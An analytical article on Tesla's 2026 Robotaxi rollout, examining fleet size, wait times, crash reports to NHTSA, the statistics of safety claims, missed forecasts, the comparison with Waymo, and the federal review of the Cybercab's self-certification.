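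Elluswamy called the growth in Tesla's mileage "literally exponential" and said people find the early part of an exponential hard to grasp. A service that grows 10% a week does grow a hundredfold in about 48 weeks, but it needs more cars to do so, because each car can drive only so many hours a day. The number of driverless Teslas on the road fell between mid-May and late July.

Total mileage matters most for judging safety, because serious crashes are so rare that a company needs many miles before a clean record means much. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the places where Waymo operates. At that rate, they would be expected to have 0.08 such crashes over 380,000 miles, so they would usually have none. The absence of serious crashes over Tesla's driverless miles therefore couldn't show that its software was as safe as a human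 driver, let alone safer. Where the miles were driven also matters, since a quiet suburb is easier to drive in than a city centre.

### Waiting for a car

Reuters reporters tried Tesla's service in all three Texas cities in the spring. In Dallas, one of them first requested a car at 4:55 p.m. on a Monday to travel about five miles from Southern Methodist University to City Hall. Uber was offering a car in 8 minutes, but Tesla's app repeatedly showed that demand was high or that no cars were available. After 36 minutes it found one 19 minutes away. The car avoided the main expressway, spent nearly 35 minutes on smaller streets and dropped him at a car park a 15-minute walk from City Hall. The whole journey, including the wait, took almost two hours.

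Tesla's support agent told him the area around City Hall was restricted, although Tesla's published map showed it inside the service area. On two more trips downtown, the app again offered drop-off points about a 15-minute walk from his destination. One car failed four times to turn left at an unusual junction and succeeded only after he told a remote attendant about the problem.

In Houston, another reporter got one ride. When she wanted a second, the app offered her the same car, 13 minutes away, and then cancelled the ride. She searched for another half hour, found nothing and took an Uber.

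A handful of rides can't show how long people usually waited in Dallas or Houston, but the evidence from Austin is better. A Reuters reporter there checked the app eight times a day for three weeks in April. The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half the time and at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter of the checks. No car was available on 27% of the checks. Tesla had launched in Austin, its oldest market, ten months earlier, and the checks included cars with monitors as well as driverless ones.

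All these tests took place before July, and by then Tesla had enlarged its driverless area in Austin. Waits probably did not improve much, because Tesla had no more driverless cars to send there, but nobody seems to have repeated the Austin test in July.

According to Bank of America's July note, Tesla's rides in San Francisco cost about 21% less than those of Waymo, Uber and Lyft, but customers waited three to four times as long. Benzinga took the long waits as a sign of healthy demand, but they could also result from Tesla's small fleet, which had shrunk to about five active cars in the whole Bay Area by mid-June. Because those cars had paid drivers, the low fares don't show that Tesla could run a driverless taxi more cheaply than Waymo.

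## Why was Tesla's fleet so small?

Tesla had plenty of cars and money. In the second quarter of 2026, it delivered about 5,300 cars a day, more than 100 times the size of its driverless fleet. At an assumed $45,000 each, another 1,000 Model Ys would have cost $45 million, less than 0.2% of the $25 billion it planned to invest that year. The long waits in Texas also suggest that passengers wanted more rides than the fleet could provide.

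When an analyst asked on the July results call which milestones would let Tesla expand faster, Musk answered that reliability was "the only thing really constraining our growth in Robotaxi", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Tesla calls improving reliability the "march of nines". Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability cuts failures from one in 100 attempts to one in 1,000, and each further nine cuts them by another factor of ten. Musk didn't say how many nines the cars had reached.

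Sceptics think the fleet was small because the software wasn't yet safe enough to run widely without monitors. Musk himself said something similar. Sceptics and Tesla disagree mostly about how much work remained and whether the other reasons Tesla's managers gave mattered much.

### Kinks, caution and new cities

Taneja, the finance chief, said Tesla wanted to fix "kinks" in a small fleet before deploying many more cars, and that some of these kinks were in operations rather than software. One operational problem is poor phone coverage. A stuck robotaxi needs help from a person over a mobile connection, and Musk complained that the signal is poor or missing even in parts of Silicon Valley. Tesla is building SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet into the Cybercab, partly to keep in contact with its taxis.

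Services like this normally start small, which explains the first few months well. That explanation is less convincing after a year, especially as the driverless fleet shrank between mid-May and late July. It is also hard to reconcile with spreading the cars over six cities. Elluswamy, the head of AI, said Tesla did this to prove that the same software works in many places with little extra effort. Three cars in Houston can show that the software works on Houston's streets, but they drive too few miles to reveal rare failures, which matter most for safety.

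Musk argued for caution by saying that if Tesla injured even one person, it would make headlines worldwide and regulators would clamp down at once. California had set a precedent in October 2023, when it suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state also accused Cruise of withholding video of the accident, and GM later closed the service. But Musk exaggerated in saying that any injury would bring a clampdown. Tesla's robotaxis had been in two crashes with minor injuries by February 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026), and the service continued.

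Musk was already cautious in April. Reuters' *Musk sounds cautious tone on robotaxis amid slower-than-expected rollout* (2026) described his update on that month's results call as "uncharacteristically downbeat". By the July call, something had therefore been slowing Tesla down for at least three months.

### Did state and city rules hold Tesla back?

Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, said the company was expanding city by city because rules vary by location and it wanted to satisfy each city's requests. Traditionally, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, states license drivers and local governments regulate road use (Axios, *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*, 2026). The three states where Tesla offered rides treated driverless taxis very differently.

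**Texas** had few requirements for robotaxis. In 2017 it barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles, according to GDN Online, so Moravy's explanation doesn't fit Austin, Dallas or Houston well. Since May 2026 the state has required a permit, but it is little more than a declaration by the company, and Waymo registered far more cars under it than Tesla did. Tesla still had practical work to do before each launch, such as training police and firefighters to deal with its cars, but Waymo had to do this too.

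Florida was also permissive. A 2019 state law lets fully autonomous vehicles run without a licensed human operator and bars local governments from adding their own requirements. Tesla opened driverless service in Miami, Orlando and Tampa within a month, which would have been difficult if each city had required a long approval process.

**California** was much stricter. A company needs a series of permits from two state agencies, first to test its cars and then to carry paying passengers without a driver. Waymo obtained seven approvals over nine years and logged more than 13 million test miles before getting the last one in 2023, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). In July 2025 Tesla had only the first permit and hadn't applied for the others. Khaleej Times' *Tesla faces difficult road ahead* reported that it had logged 562 test miles in the state since 2016. A year later its Bay Area service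 still ran with a driver under the limousine-type permit (EVwire, 2026).

California's rules kept driverless Teslas off its roads, which accounts for part of the gap with Waymo, which drove more than half of its driverless miles there. But Tesla had barely started the process that Waymo completed, and the rules can't explain why Tesla had only about 20 driverless cars in Austin.

Federal rules did not obstruct the Model Y, which has a steering wheel and pedals. They matter more for the Cybercab, whose certification NHTSA began reviewing in September (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). But in July, Moravy had said Tesla needed nothing more from the federal government to increase Cybercab numbers.

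State rules could become a bigger problem later. An analyst on the July call asked about states that might require particular sensors, and Moravy called developments in New Jersey "a little bit disheartening". A rule requiring lidar or radar would exclude every car Tesla makes. But Tesla wasn't offering rides in New Jersey, so the developments there had no effect on its fleet in July.

### The crashes Tesla reported

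Companies with automated driving systems must report crashes to NHTSA, which can act to remove vehicles from the road if it finds a safety defect. Each report contains data fields, such as speed and location, and a short narrative of what happened. For most of a year, Tesla marked every narrative as confidential business information. No other operator did this, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Outsiders could see that a Tesla had hit a fixed object, for example, but not how or why.

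Tesla released all 17 crash narratives in May 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces them with the speeds, which averaged just under 6 mph. A safety monitor was in the car during every crash.

In eight of the crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, which was stopped in six of them. In seven, the Tesla hit something while the software was driving. It backed into an electricity pole at 1 mph in one, clipped a trailer hitch at 18 mph in another and drove into a metal chain across a car park entrance in a third. In a fourth, the software braked and steered away from a dog that had run into a junction, but the car still hit it at 27 mph. In the remaining two crashes, a remote operator had taken over and drove into a fence in one and a construction barricade in the other.

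The details showed that Tesla wasn't hiding a series of terrible accidents, and they made its software look better than the crash count alone had. But Tesla's secrecy kept the public from learning about the first remote-driving crash for ten months.

The filings don't show how many crashes the monitors prevented, though, so seventeen minor crashes could mean that the software was nearly ready to drive alone or that the monitors were good at their job.

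### "Zero notable incidents"

On the July call, Elluswamy said the driverless cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". He didn't define "notable", so this claim is hard to test. He also said that in every reported incident somebody else had run into a stationary Tesla, which is very probably wrong.

Two days earlier, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) had described four new crash reports. In Houston in May, a Model Y got stuck on a dead-end street, and a remote operator trying to free it drove it into a tree stump at 2 mph. In Dallas the same month, a Tesla turned into a car park entrance at 5 mph and hit a metal chain, as another had done in Austin eight months before. In the other two crashes, both in Austin, a vehicle reversed into the Tesla, but one of those reports is inconsistent, because the Tesla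 is stopped in the narrative and backing up in a data field.

The Houston and Dallas cars were almost certainly driverless. Electrek described three crashes from May, and *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, also counted three driverless crashes that month. Elluswamy might have left out Houston because a person was driving, but the software was driving in Dallas. Neither crash was serious, and his claim would have been easier to defend if he had said only that there had been no serious injuries.

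The Houston crash also shows why remote operation could limit the fleet. By the end of September, Tesla had reported five crashes with a remote operator driving, according to Motorhead, and in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own. Tesla doesn't publish how often operators take over, so outsiders can't work out how risky remote driving is. But if cars often get stuck, a bigger fleet needs more people on call, and Tesla saves less on labour.

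Waymo's remote staff give its cars advice, which the software may reject. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey in February 2026, Waymo wrote that it had never used remote driving. It does have a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 mph, which would have suited the Houston street. Waymo said it had used this tool only in training. Motorhead found no crash involving a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

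Motorhead counts 24 driverless Tesla crashes in later filings, up to the end of September: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Adding the 19 crashes with a monitor aboard brings the total to 43. One of the driverless crashes led to hospital treatment. This may be the Dallas crash described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and one of its two riders later reported seeking medical care.

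Cybercabs had been in eight crashes by November. Four involved driverless cars, and the other four involved cars with steering wheels and a human supervisor, Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Accounts of the injuries conflict. Loynds mentions hospital treatment after a 5 mph crash in Austin, but Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* places both injury crashes in faster tests with a driver aboard.

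Crash reports also miss bad driving that doesn't cause a crash. In October NHTSA began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency listed no crashes or injuries. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to grant the petition, and the allegation was unproven.

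### Comparing crash rates

Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once per 57,000 miles up to mid-January, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, and concluded that they crashed about eight times as often as human drivers. That comparison depends heavily on the crash rate used for human drivers. NHTSA's estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles covers only crashes that the police recorded, and TechSpot gives one per 200,000 miles as a more realistic rate that includes unreported crashes.

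| Drivers | What counts as a crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis, nearly all with monitors, to mid-January 2026 | Anything reported to NHTSA | 57,000 |
| Driverless Tesla robotaxis, to September 2026 | Anything reported to NHTSA | about 80,000 |
| People | Minor collisions, by Tesla's figure | 229,000 |
| People | Crashes recorded by police, plus an allowance for unreported ones | 200,000 |
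| People | Crashes recorded by police | 500,000 |

All of these comparisons are unfair to Tesla because its reports include minor incidents, such as a pedicab brushing the mirror of a stopped car and a tyre touching a kerb at 2 mph. People rarely report such incidents to the police or anyone else. But the first rate was probably better than the software would have achieved without the monitors. The table is not good evidence that Tesla's cars were eight times as dangerous as human drivers, and it provides no evidence that they were safer.

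The driverless cars may have been improving. Motorhead's figures suggest that they went about twice as far between crashes in August and September as they had before, although its headline says the opposite. Nine of the 24 crashes happened by the end of July, when the cars had driven a little over 400,000 miles, and the other 15 happened over the next million and a half miles. With so few crashes, some of the difference could be luck.

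Waymo's published comparison is more useful because it applies the same threshold of harm to its own cars and to human drivers, which excludes incidents that injure nobody, such as scraped kerbs. Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It then compares that rate with its own crashes per driverless mile, regardless of who was at fault.

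On this basis, Waymo reported 94% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Smart Cities Dive. The 94% probably refers to serious injuries. By Waymo's benchmark of 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 44 such crashes over the 220 million miles Waymo had driven by March, and a 94% reduction would leave about three.

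Waymo does these calculations itself, and it chooses where its cars drive and when to suspend service, for example during floods. Adjusting for location can't remove all of that advantage. But the difference between 44 crashes and three is too large to be due to chance, and only a very large error in the benchmark would eliminate it.

### What 380,000 miles can and can't show

Tesla can't yet make the same comparison, because even human drivers considerably worse than average would also usually go 380,000 miles without a serious-injury crash.

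Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a clean record proves. Suppose that serious crashes happen at random, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−rn). If the true rate were high, a clean record would be very unlikely, so the record lets us rule out high rates. The usual cut-off is a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

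With no serious crashes in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. For Tesla's 380,000 miles, that is one serious crash per 127,000 miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is one per 5 million miles. Tesla's record was therefore compatible with its driverless cars seriously injuring people almost 40 times as often as human drivers do. They were probably much less dangerous than that, but the mileage alone couldn't rule it out.

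Tesla would need 15 million driverless miles without a serious-injury crash to show with the same confidence that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. At July's estimated 38,000 miles a week, that would take more than seven years, while Waymo's fleet drives as far in about four weeks. Even if Tesla had no serious injuries in the nearly 2 million miles it had reached by September, the upper bound on its serious-injury crash rate would fall only to about one per 670,000 miles.

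Tesla's real position is even worse than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that the software stays the same, and Tesla keeps changing it. A new version is probably better than the last, but it could make mistakes that the old one didn't, so miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

Elluswamy called the record "a huge validation of Tesla's entire AI approach", meaning driving with cameras alone. The record shows that a camera-only car can carry passengers around parts of six cities with no human driver inside, which many experts had doubted, but it can't show that the car drives as safely as a human.

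A small fleet gathers evidence about safety slowly, but expanding it before Tesla has that evidence could hurt people. Tesla could drive many more miles with monitors, as Waymo did in California, though that costs money and the monitors' interventions make the results harder to interpret. Tesla also collects data from customers' cars running FSD, but those miles can't show what would have happened without a driver watching.

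### Waiting for version 15 and the Cybercab

After the July results, JPMorgan's analysts visited Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, and met the company's investor relations team. According to *关于Robotaxi规模化部署和Optimus机器人上市节奏，这是摩根大通特斯拉工厂的最新调研*, by the Chinese financial journalist 许, Tesla told the analysts that the next big expansion of the fleet depended on version 15 of FSD, due by the end of the year. Managers compared the expected improvement with the step from version 13 to version 14, which brought a much larger neural network, let the software consider more information at once and cut its reaction delay by about 20%.

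Elluswamy had said on the call that version 15 consisted of about seven major improvements, and that the robotaxis were already running an early build that included 40% of that work. JPMorgan expected the fleet to grow noticeably faster between late 2026 and early 2027.

This is good evidence for the sceptics, and it comes from Tesla. If the July software had been reliable enough for hundreds of driverless cars, Tesla wouldn't have needed to wait for the next version before adding them. The way Tesla used its cars also suggests that the software wasn't ready. Its robotaxis had not yet driven on faster roads without an employee inside, as Electrek pointed out, and in several cities they avoided the centre.

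Tesla also told JPMorgan that it was limiting the number of Model Ys it added because it expected to have many Cybercabs soon. That makes some commercial sense, since a company has little reason to build a large fleet of a model it is about to replace. But the Cybercab wasn't ready either. Musk said that its new chassis handles differently from Tesla's other cars, so employees first had to collect driving data in Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels and pedals. The Cybercab would also run the same version 15 software as the Model Y, so switching cars wouldn't remove the need for better software.

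The coming Cybercab can't explain why Tesla had about 30 Model Ys in service, though it might have explained a fleet of hundreds instead of thousands. A few hundred more cars would have shortened the waits and produced evidence about safety much faster, and Tesla could have sold them or used them for something else once the Cybercabs arrived.

The software is therefore the most likely main reason for the small fleet, with operating problems such as remote assistance contributing and state rules mattering mainly in California. This doesn't show that Tesla's approach can't work, because a company one good software release away from expanding would look much the same from outside as one several years away. CTV News (2026) reported that Barclays' analysts took a similar view after the call, writing that "more is needed to show that Tesla's capabilities are inflecting".

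## Did the fleet grow as Tesla had forecast?

Tesla and Musk missed their main dated forecasts for Robotaxi up to mid-2026, one by a few weeks and others by a factor of nearly ten or more. The fleet grew very fast from August, after Tesla's managers had stopped giving numbers and dates.

### Forecasts with a deadline

CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025) quotes Musk's July 2025 forecast to investors that the service would reach "probably half the population of the U.S. by the end of the year". At the end of that year, Tesla offered rides around Austin and in the San Francisco Bay Area, always with an employee in the car. About 3% of Americans live in those two metropolitan areas, and Tesla served only part of each. Musk had said he was assuming regulators would approve, but Texas and Florida required no approval at the time, and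 in California Tesla hadn't applied for most of the permits it needed.

Musk also overestimated the number of cars. At a company event in 2019, he predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla had none until 2025. In October 2025 he said on the *All-In* podcast that Tesla would probably have 1,000 or more cars in the Bay Area and 500 or more around Austin by the end of the year. In April 2026 it had 107 active cars in the Bay Area and 58 in all of Texas. Kothari notes that the pay package shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 includes a target of a million robotaxis in operation, but that target isn't due for years.

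Tesla came closest to its forecasts in expanding to new cities. In January 2026 it planned to launch in seven more metropolitan areas in the first half of the year: Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando, Tampa, Phoenix and Las Vegas. Fortune described the plan more loosely, as seven new areas in 2026. Dallas and Houston opened in time, and the three Florida cities followed in July. Phoenix and Las Vegas apparently still had no service in mid-October. Tesla then operated in seven cities in Texas, Florida and California, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief.

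| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None |
| Service for half the US population | End of 2025 | Parts of two metropolitan areas, with an employee in every car |
| 1,000 cars in the Bay Area, 500 around Austin | End of 2025 | 107 in the Bay Area and 58 in Texas in April 2026 |
| Seven more metropolitan areas | End of June 2026 | Two on time, three in July |

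A delay of a few weeks in three cities is ordinary for any company, and Waymo was also behind on its plans. In February it said that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026. It was serving six metropolitan areas then and 15 US cities by the end of October, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). If both counts use the same boundaries, which they may not, Waymo added about nine cities in nine months.

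But the number of cities is an easy target, because opening one takes only a few cars. In late May, Tesla had three driverless cars in Dallas and three in Houston, and could already count both cities. Tesla missed its forecasts for cars and population, the ones that mattered for revenue, by far more.

### From dozens of cars to hundreds

Tesla seems to have taken the last safety monitors out of its Austin cars in August, seven months after the first driverless passenger rides. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, wrote on 20 August that the Austin fleet now appeared to be fully autonomous.

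The Cybercab joined the service in Austin on 3 September, almost two years after Tesla had shown the prototype. The launch involved only a small number of cars, and Musk was absent, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. At the launch, Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than a million miles with no employee inside (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The total was nearly 2 million by the end of September, according to Tesla's third-quarter results, which 苏 (2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*) cites in kilometres. DoNews puts the total at about 3.1 million by 18 October.

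| Date in 2026 | Driverless miles in total | Average per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | – |
| 3 September | 1 million | about 100,000 |
| 30 September | nearly 2 million | about 260,000 |
| 18 October | about 3.1 million | about 430,000 |

Tesla also said that its total driverless mileage had grown eightfold during the third quarter. That puts the total at roughly 250,000 miles at the end of June and implies about 40,000 miles a week in the first three weeks of July, close to the earlier estimate of 38,000. In Tesla's best week, in October, its cars drove 558,000 miles, a fourteenfold increase in about three months, or roughly 23% a week. Elluswamy's remark in July that the mileage was growing exponentially held true for the next three months, although it had sounded like an excuse for a tiny fleet.

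The number of cars is harder to determine. Tesla had 420 vehicles registered in Texas in early September, according to Reuters figures in TechRadar, up from 175 in mid-July, according to Bank of America. Only 45 of the 420 were Cybercabs. Basenor had reported that Cybercabs outnumbered driverless Model Ys in Texas by the end of June, which suggested that a large part of the 175 were Cybercabs that couldn't yet take the public. But unless Tesla removed some Cybercabs from the list over the summer, at most 45 of the 175 were Cybercabs and at least 130 were Model Ys, several times as many as were carrying passengers without an employee.

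Cybercab numbers then rose quickly. Tesla had more than 300 in Austin by 10 October, though not necessarily all in service. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company had registered that many in the state by late November. It added 285 of them on a single day, Thanksgiving, 26 November. Registered cars aren't necessarily in service, however, and riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107.

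The most quoted figure for December has the same weakness. Kothari reported that Robotaxi Tracker put Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles on 2 December. If riders had seen only about 500 Cybercabs a few days earlier, that total almost certainly includes hundreds of registered cars that nobody had yet seen carrying a passenger. Even this generous count is lower than the 1,500 cars that Musk had expected in Austin and the Bay Area a year earlier.

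Mileage gives a rough estimate of how many cars were in service. Waymo's cars averaged about 1,300 miles each per week in the spring, and at that rate Tesla would have needed about 430 cars to cover its 558,000 miles. It would have needed more if its cars ran fewer hours a day than Waymo's, which they may have, since DoNews gives Tesla's service hours as 6 a.m. to midnight. So Tesla probably had several hundred driverless cars in service by mid-October, up from roughly 30 in July.

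Most of this growth was in Austin. Tesla drove 438,000 of the 558,000 miles there and 120,000 in all its other cities together. At Waymo's mileage per car, 120,000 miles would take about 90 cars across Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. At the start of December, Tesla extended its Austin service area to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. The Cybercab was then running only in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to start Cybercab rides in Miami on 10 December. Its Model Ys had been carrying passengers in Miami since July, although some coverage made the Cybercab plan sound like Tesla's arrival there.

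### What counts towards 10 million "autonomous" miles

On 2 December Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. It gave no details, and Kothari points out that the total could include rides with an employee aboard, or even test drives from before the service opened. There is some reason to suspect this, because Tesla used a stricter word, "unsupervised", for its July and September totals.

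The earlier figures limit how much of the total could have been driverless. If all of it was, Tesla would have driven 6.9 million driverless miles in the six and a half weeks after 18 October, or almost 1.1 million a week. Its weekly driverless mileage would have had to grow by about 18% every week, which is fast but slower than in the previous three months.

If Tesla also counted paid rides with monitors, which had come to about 2.1 million miles by July, the December total would include at most 7.9 million driverless miles. Including test drives would lower that number further. But if Tesla had only matched its best October week every week after that, it would still have reached about 6.7 million driverless miles by 2 December.

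The true figure is therefore probably between 7 and 10 million. Even 7 million is at least 17 times July's total, so the vague wording matters less for judging growth than for judging safety. The crash rate would be too low if Tesla divided its driverless cars' crashes by a mileage that included supervised driving.

Kothari also compares Tesla's 10 million miles with Waymo's early history. Waymo said in 2020 that its first 10 million miles had taken ten years, and Tesla reached the same total in under 18 months of service. The comparison overstates Tesla's advantage, because most of Waymo's early miles were test drives in a handful of cars while the technology was still being invented. Tesla had also spent years developing its software before the first paid ride, using data from customers' cars. The comparison does show that a carmaker with a working system can add miles much faster than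 Waymo could in its first decade.

### Did Tesla beat Waymo in Austin?

In late October, X user Jason Scharf posted a Robotaxi Tracker chart of driverless miles in Austin and suggested that the battle for the city might already be over. Musk replied, "It was never a real contest." Lambert found that the chart compared Tesla's 438,000 miles in the week ending 18 October with Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 from April to June.

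Musk was comparing Tesla's best week ever with a Waymo average that was about four months old, the most favourable comparison available. Tesla was ahead for that one week. Its mileage in Austin had risen 30% that week, so it had driven about 337,000 miles the week before, well below Waymo's spring average.

Waymo may also have had an unusually weak spring. It stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and paused service in some Texas cities because of flooding. It is unclear how much either change affected Austin.

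Newer figures for Austin don't exist yet. Waymo's average for July to September should appear around the end of December. October will be part of the following quarter's average, due around the end of March 2027. That average won't show how much Waymo drove in the week Musk was talking about.

California's newest published data cover July to September. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state during those months, 18% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 2.5 million miles a week in California alone, four and a half times what Tesla drove everywhere in its best week. If Waymo's mileage in Austin also grew by 18%, which is a guess, it averaged about 479,000 miles a week over the summer, still more than Tesla's 438,000.

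Even then, Tesla would have been only about a week behind at its rate of growth. It very likely overtook Waymo in Austin, measured in miles, sometime in the autumn. Musk probably claimed this a little too early, and he was plainly wrong that there had never been a contest. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 21.1 million driverless miles in Austin, while Tesla had driven about 250,000 in all its cities.

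Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in the spring, seven times Tesla's 558,000. Lambert notes that Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area each had more Waymo miles per week than Tesla's whole network. But the ratio had been about 100 in July, so Tesla had closed most of the gap in three months. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reported at the end of October that Waymo's total had passed 300 million miles. At its spring pace, Waymo would have passed that mark in August, so the actual total was probably well above 300 million.

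Mileage is also an unreliable guide to the number of rides. In California, Waymo's mileage rose 18% in the third quarter while its rides fell 3%, to 4.08 million. Its cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the distance, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including that the fleet had grown faster than demand and that Waymo had sent cars out to prepare new areas. Rides rose sharply in September, to about 357,000 a week, a record for the state.

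Tesla doesn't publish its share of empty miles, which could easily be high because the company is putting hundreds of new cars on the road. If its cars drove 8 miles for every paid trip, as Waymo's did, 558,000 miles would have been about 70,000 rides a week, roughly a fifth of Waymo's rides in California alone.

### The federal review of the Cybercab

The fleet's growth since September depends heavily on the Cybercab, whose legality is in question. In the United States, carmakers don't need government approval before selling a new model. NHTSA writes safety standards, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets all those that apply, and the agency can check afterwards, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

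Many of these standards assume a human driver and set requirements for parts such as brake pedals and mirrors, which the Cybercab lacks. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption, as Amazon's Zoox did for its robotaxi. The agency approved that request in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab complies with every standard that applies to it. It probably did so partly because federal law has long limited exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer, far too few for the fleet Musk wants.

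NHTSA opened its review on 3 September, the day the Cybercab entered service, and estimated that the review covered 1,000 cars. The agency is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, especially how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply. The dispute is mainly about whether they do. Tesla could argue that a rule about the brake pedal doesn't apply to a car without one. The opposing argument is that the Cybercab fails to meet a rule requiring a driver-operated brake. The answer may depend on how each standard is worded.

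The agency sent Tesla 21 requests for information. Tesla asked for more time and got 30 more days, until 30 October, according to 苏. Tesla replied, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the public version of its reply contains no information, so outsiders can't judge how good its legal case is. The secrecy isn't good evidence of a weak case, because Tesla was similarly secretive about its crash reports, which turned out to be less damaging than many had suspected.

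If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab fails a standard that applies to it, federal law would require Tesla to recall the cars and fix them. Tesla also couldn't sell more or put more into service until the cars complied, and it could face fines. An ordinary recall might replace a part or update software, but a missing steering wheel isn't easy to fix that way. Tesla could rebuild the cars with controls, which it has already done for some test vehicles. It could also apply for an exemption, ask the agency to treat the failure as unimportant for safety, or fight the decision in court.

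The review could take most of the fleet off the road. In late November Tesla had 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas, out of a fleet that Robotaxi Tracker put at about 1,300 a few days later. If the Cybercabs all had to stop, Tesla would be left with its Model Ys, which have ordinary controls and aren't part of the review. Musk also plans a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals, according to Kothari, and it would raise the same legal question.

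A sudden ban still seems unlikely. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency fully supports the development of automated vehicles, and it has begun rewriting several of the standards at issue, including those on brake pedals and mirrors. But the existing rules stay in force until it finishes, Xinhua reported. Tesla still added cars in Austin and started in Dallas after the review opened, and by early December the agency had announced no finding. The most likely harm to Tesla is a delay, or a cap on the number of cars if it ends up needing an exemption.

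### Was the July fleet small by choice?

The autumn's growth is good evidence that in July Tesla was not short of cars or money and did not lack permission in Texas. The number of Model Ys registered in the state rose from at most 175 in mid-July to 375 in early September, just before the Cybercab began carrying the public. This increase also undermines one of Tesla's explanations, that it was holding back on Model Ys because Cybercabs were coming.

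The fleet was small by choice in the limited sense that Tesla could have put more cars on the road. It is harder to tell whether Tesla was being careful with software that was already good enough or waiting for the software to become good enough.

The timing gives some support to the kinder explanation. Tesla had told JPMorgan that the next big expansion would have to wait for version 15 of its driving software, due by the end of the year, but the expansion began in August. Software rarely changes drastically in a month, so the July version can't have been very far from what Tesla thought acceptable. The 30 cars were not a sign that Tesla was years away from running hundreds.

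But Musk had said in July that reliability was the constraint on growth, and nothing that happened later contradicts him. The robotaxis were already running an early build of version 15, and Tesla may have improved it over the summer just enough to ease that constraint. The longer distances between crashes in August and September are consistent with such an improvement, though easier routes or luck could also explain them.

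Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report, in October, is better evidence about the software. It lists no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the 3.1 million miles, according to DoNews. Tesla estimates from police data that human drivers would have caused nine injury crashes over the same distance. If Tesla's cars had injury crashes at that rate, the chance of having none would be e^(−9), or about one in 8,000.

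Motorhead found a driverless crash before the end of September that sent someone to hospital, so either Tesla counts injuries differently or its count of zero is wrong. One such crash would still be far fewer than the nine expected of human drivers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because Tesla published it about its own cars, and nine is the right number only if the human drivers were on the same kinds of streets at the same times of day. It is also little evidence about serious injuries, because by Waymo's benchmark human drivers would have had only 0.6 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a record of none would be unsurprising for them too.

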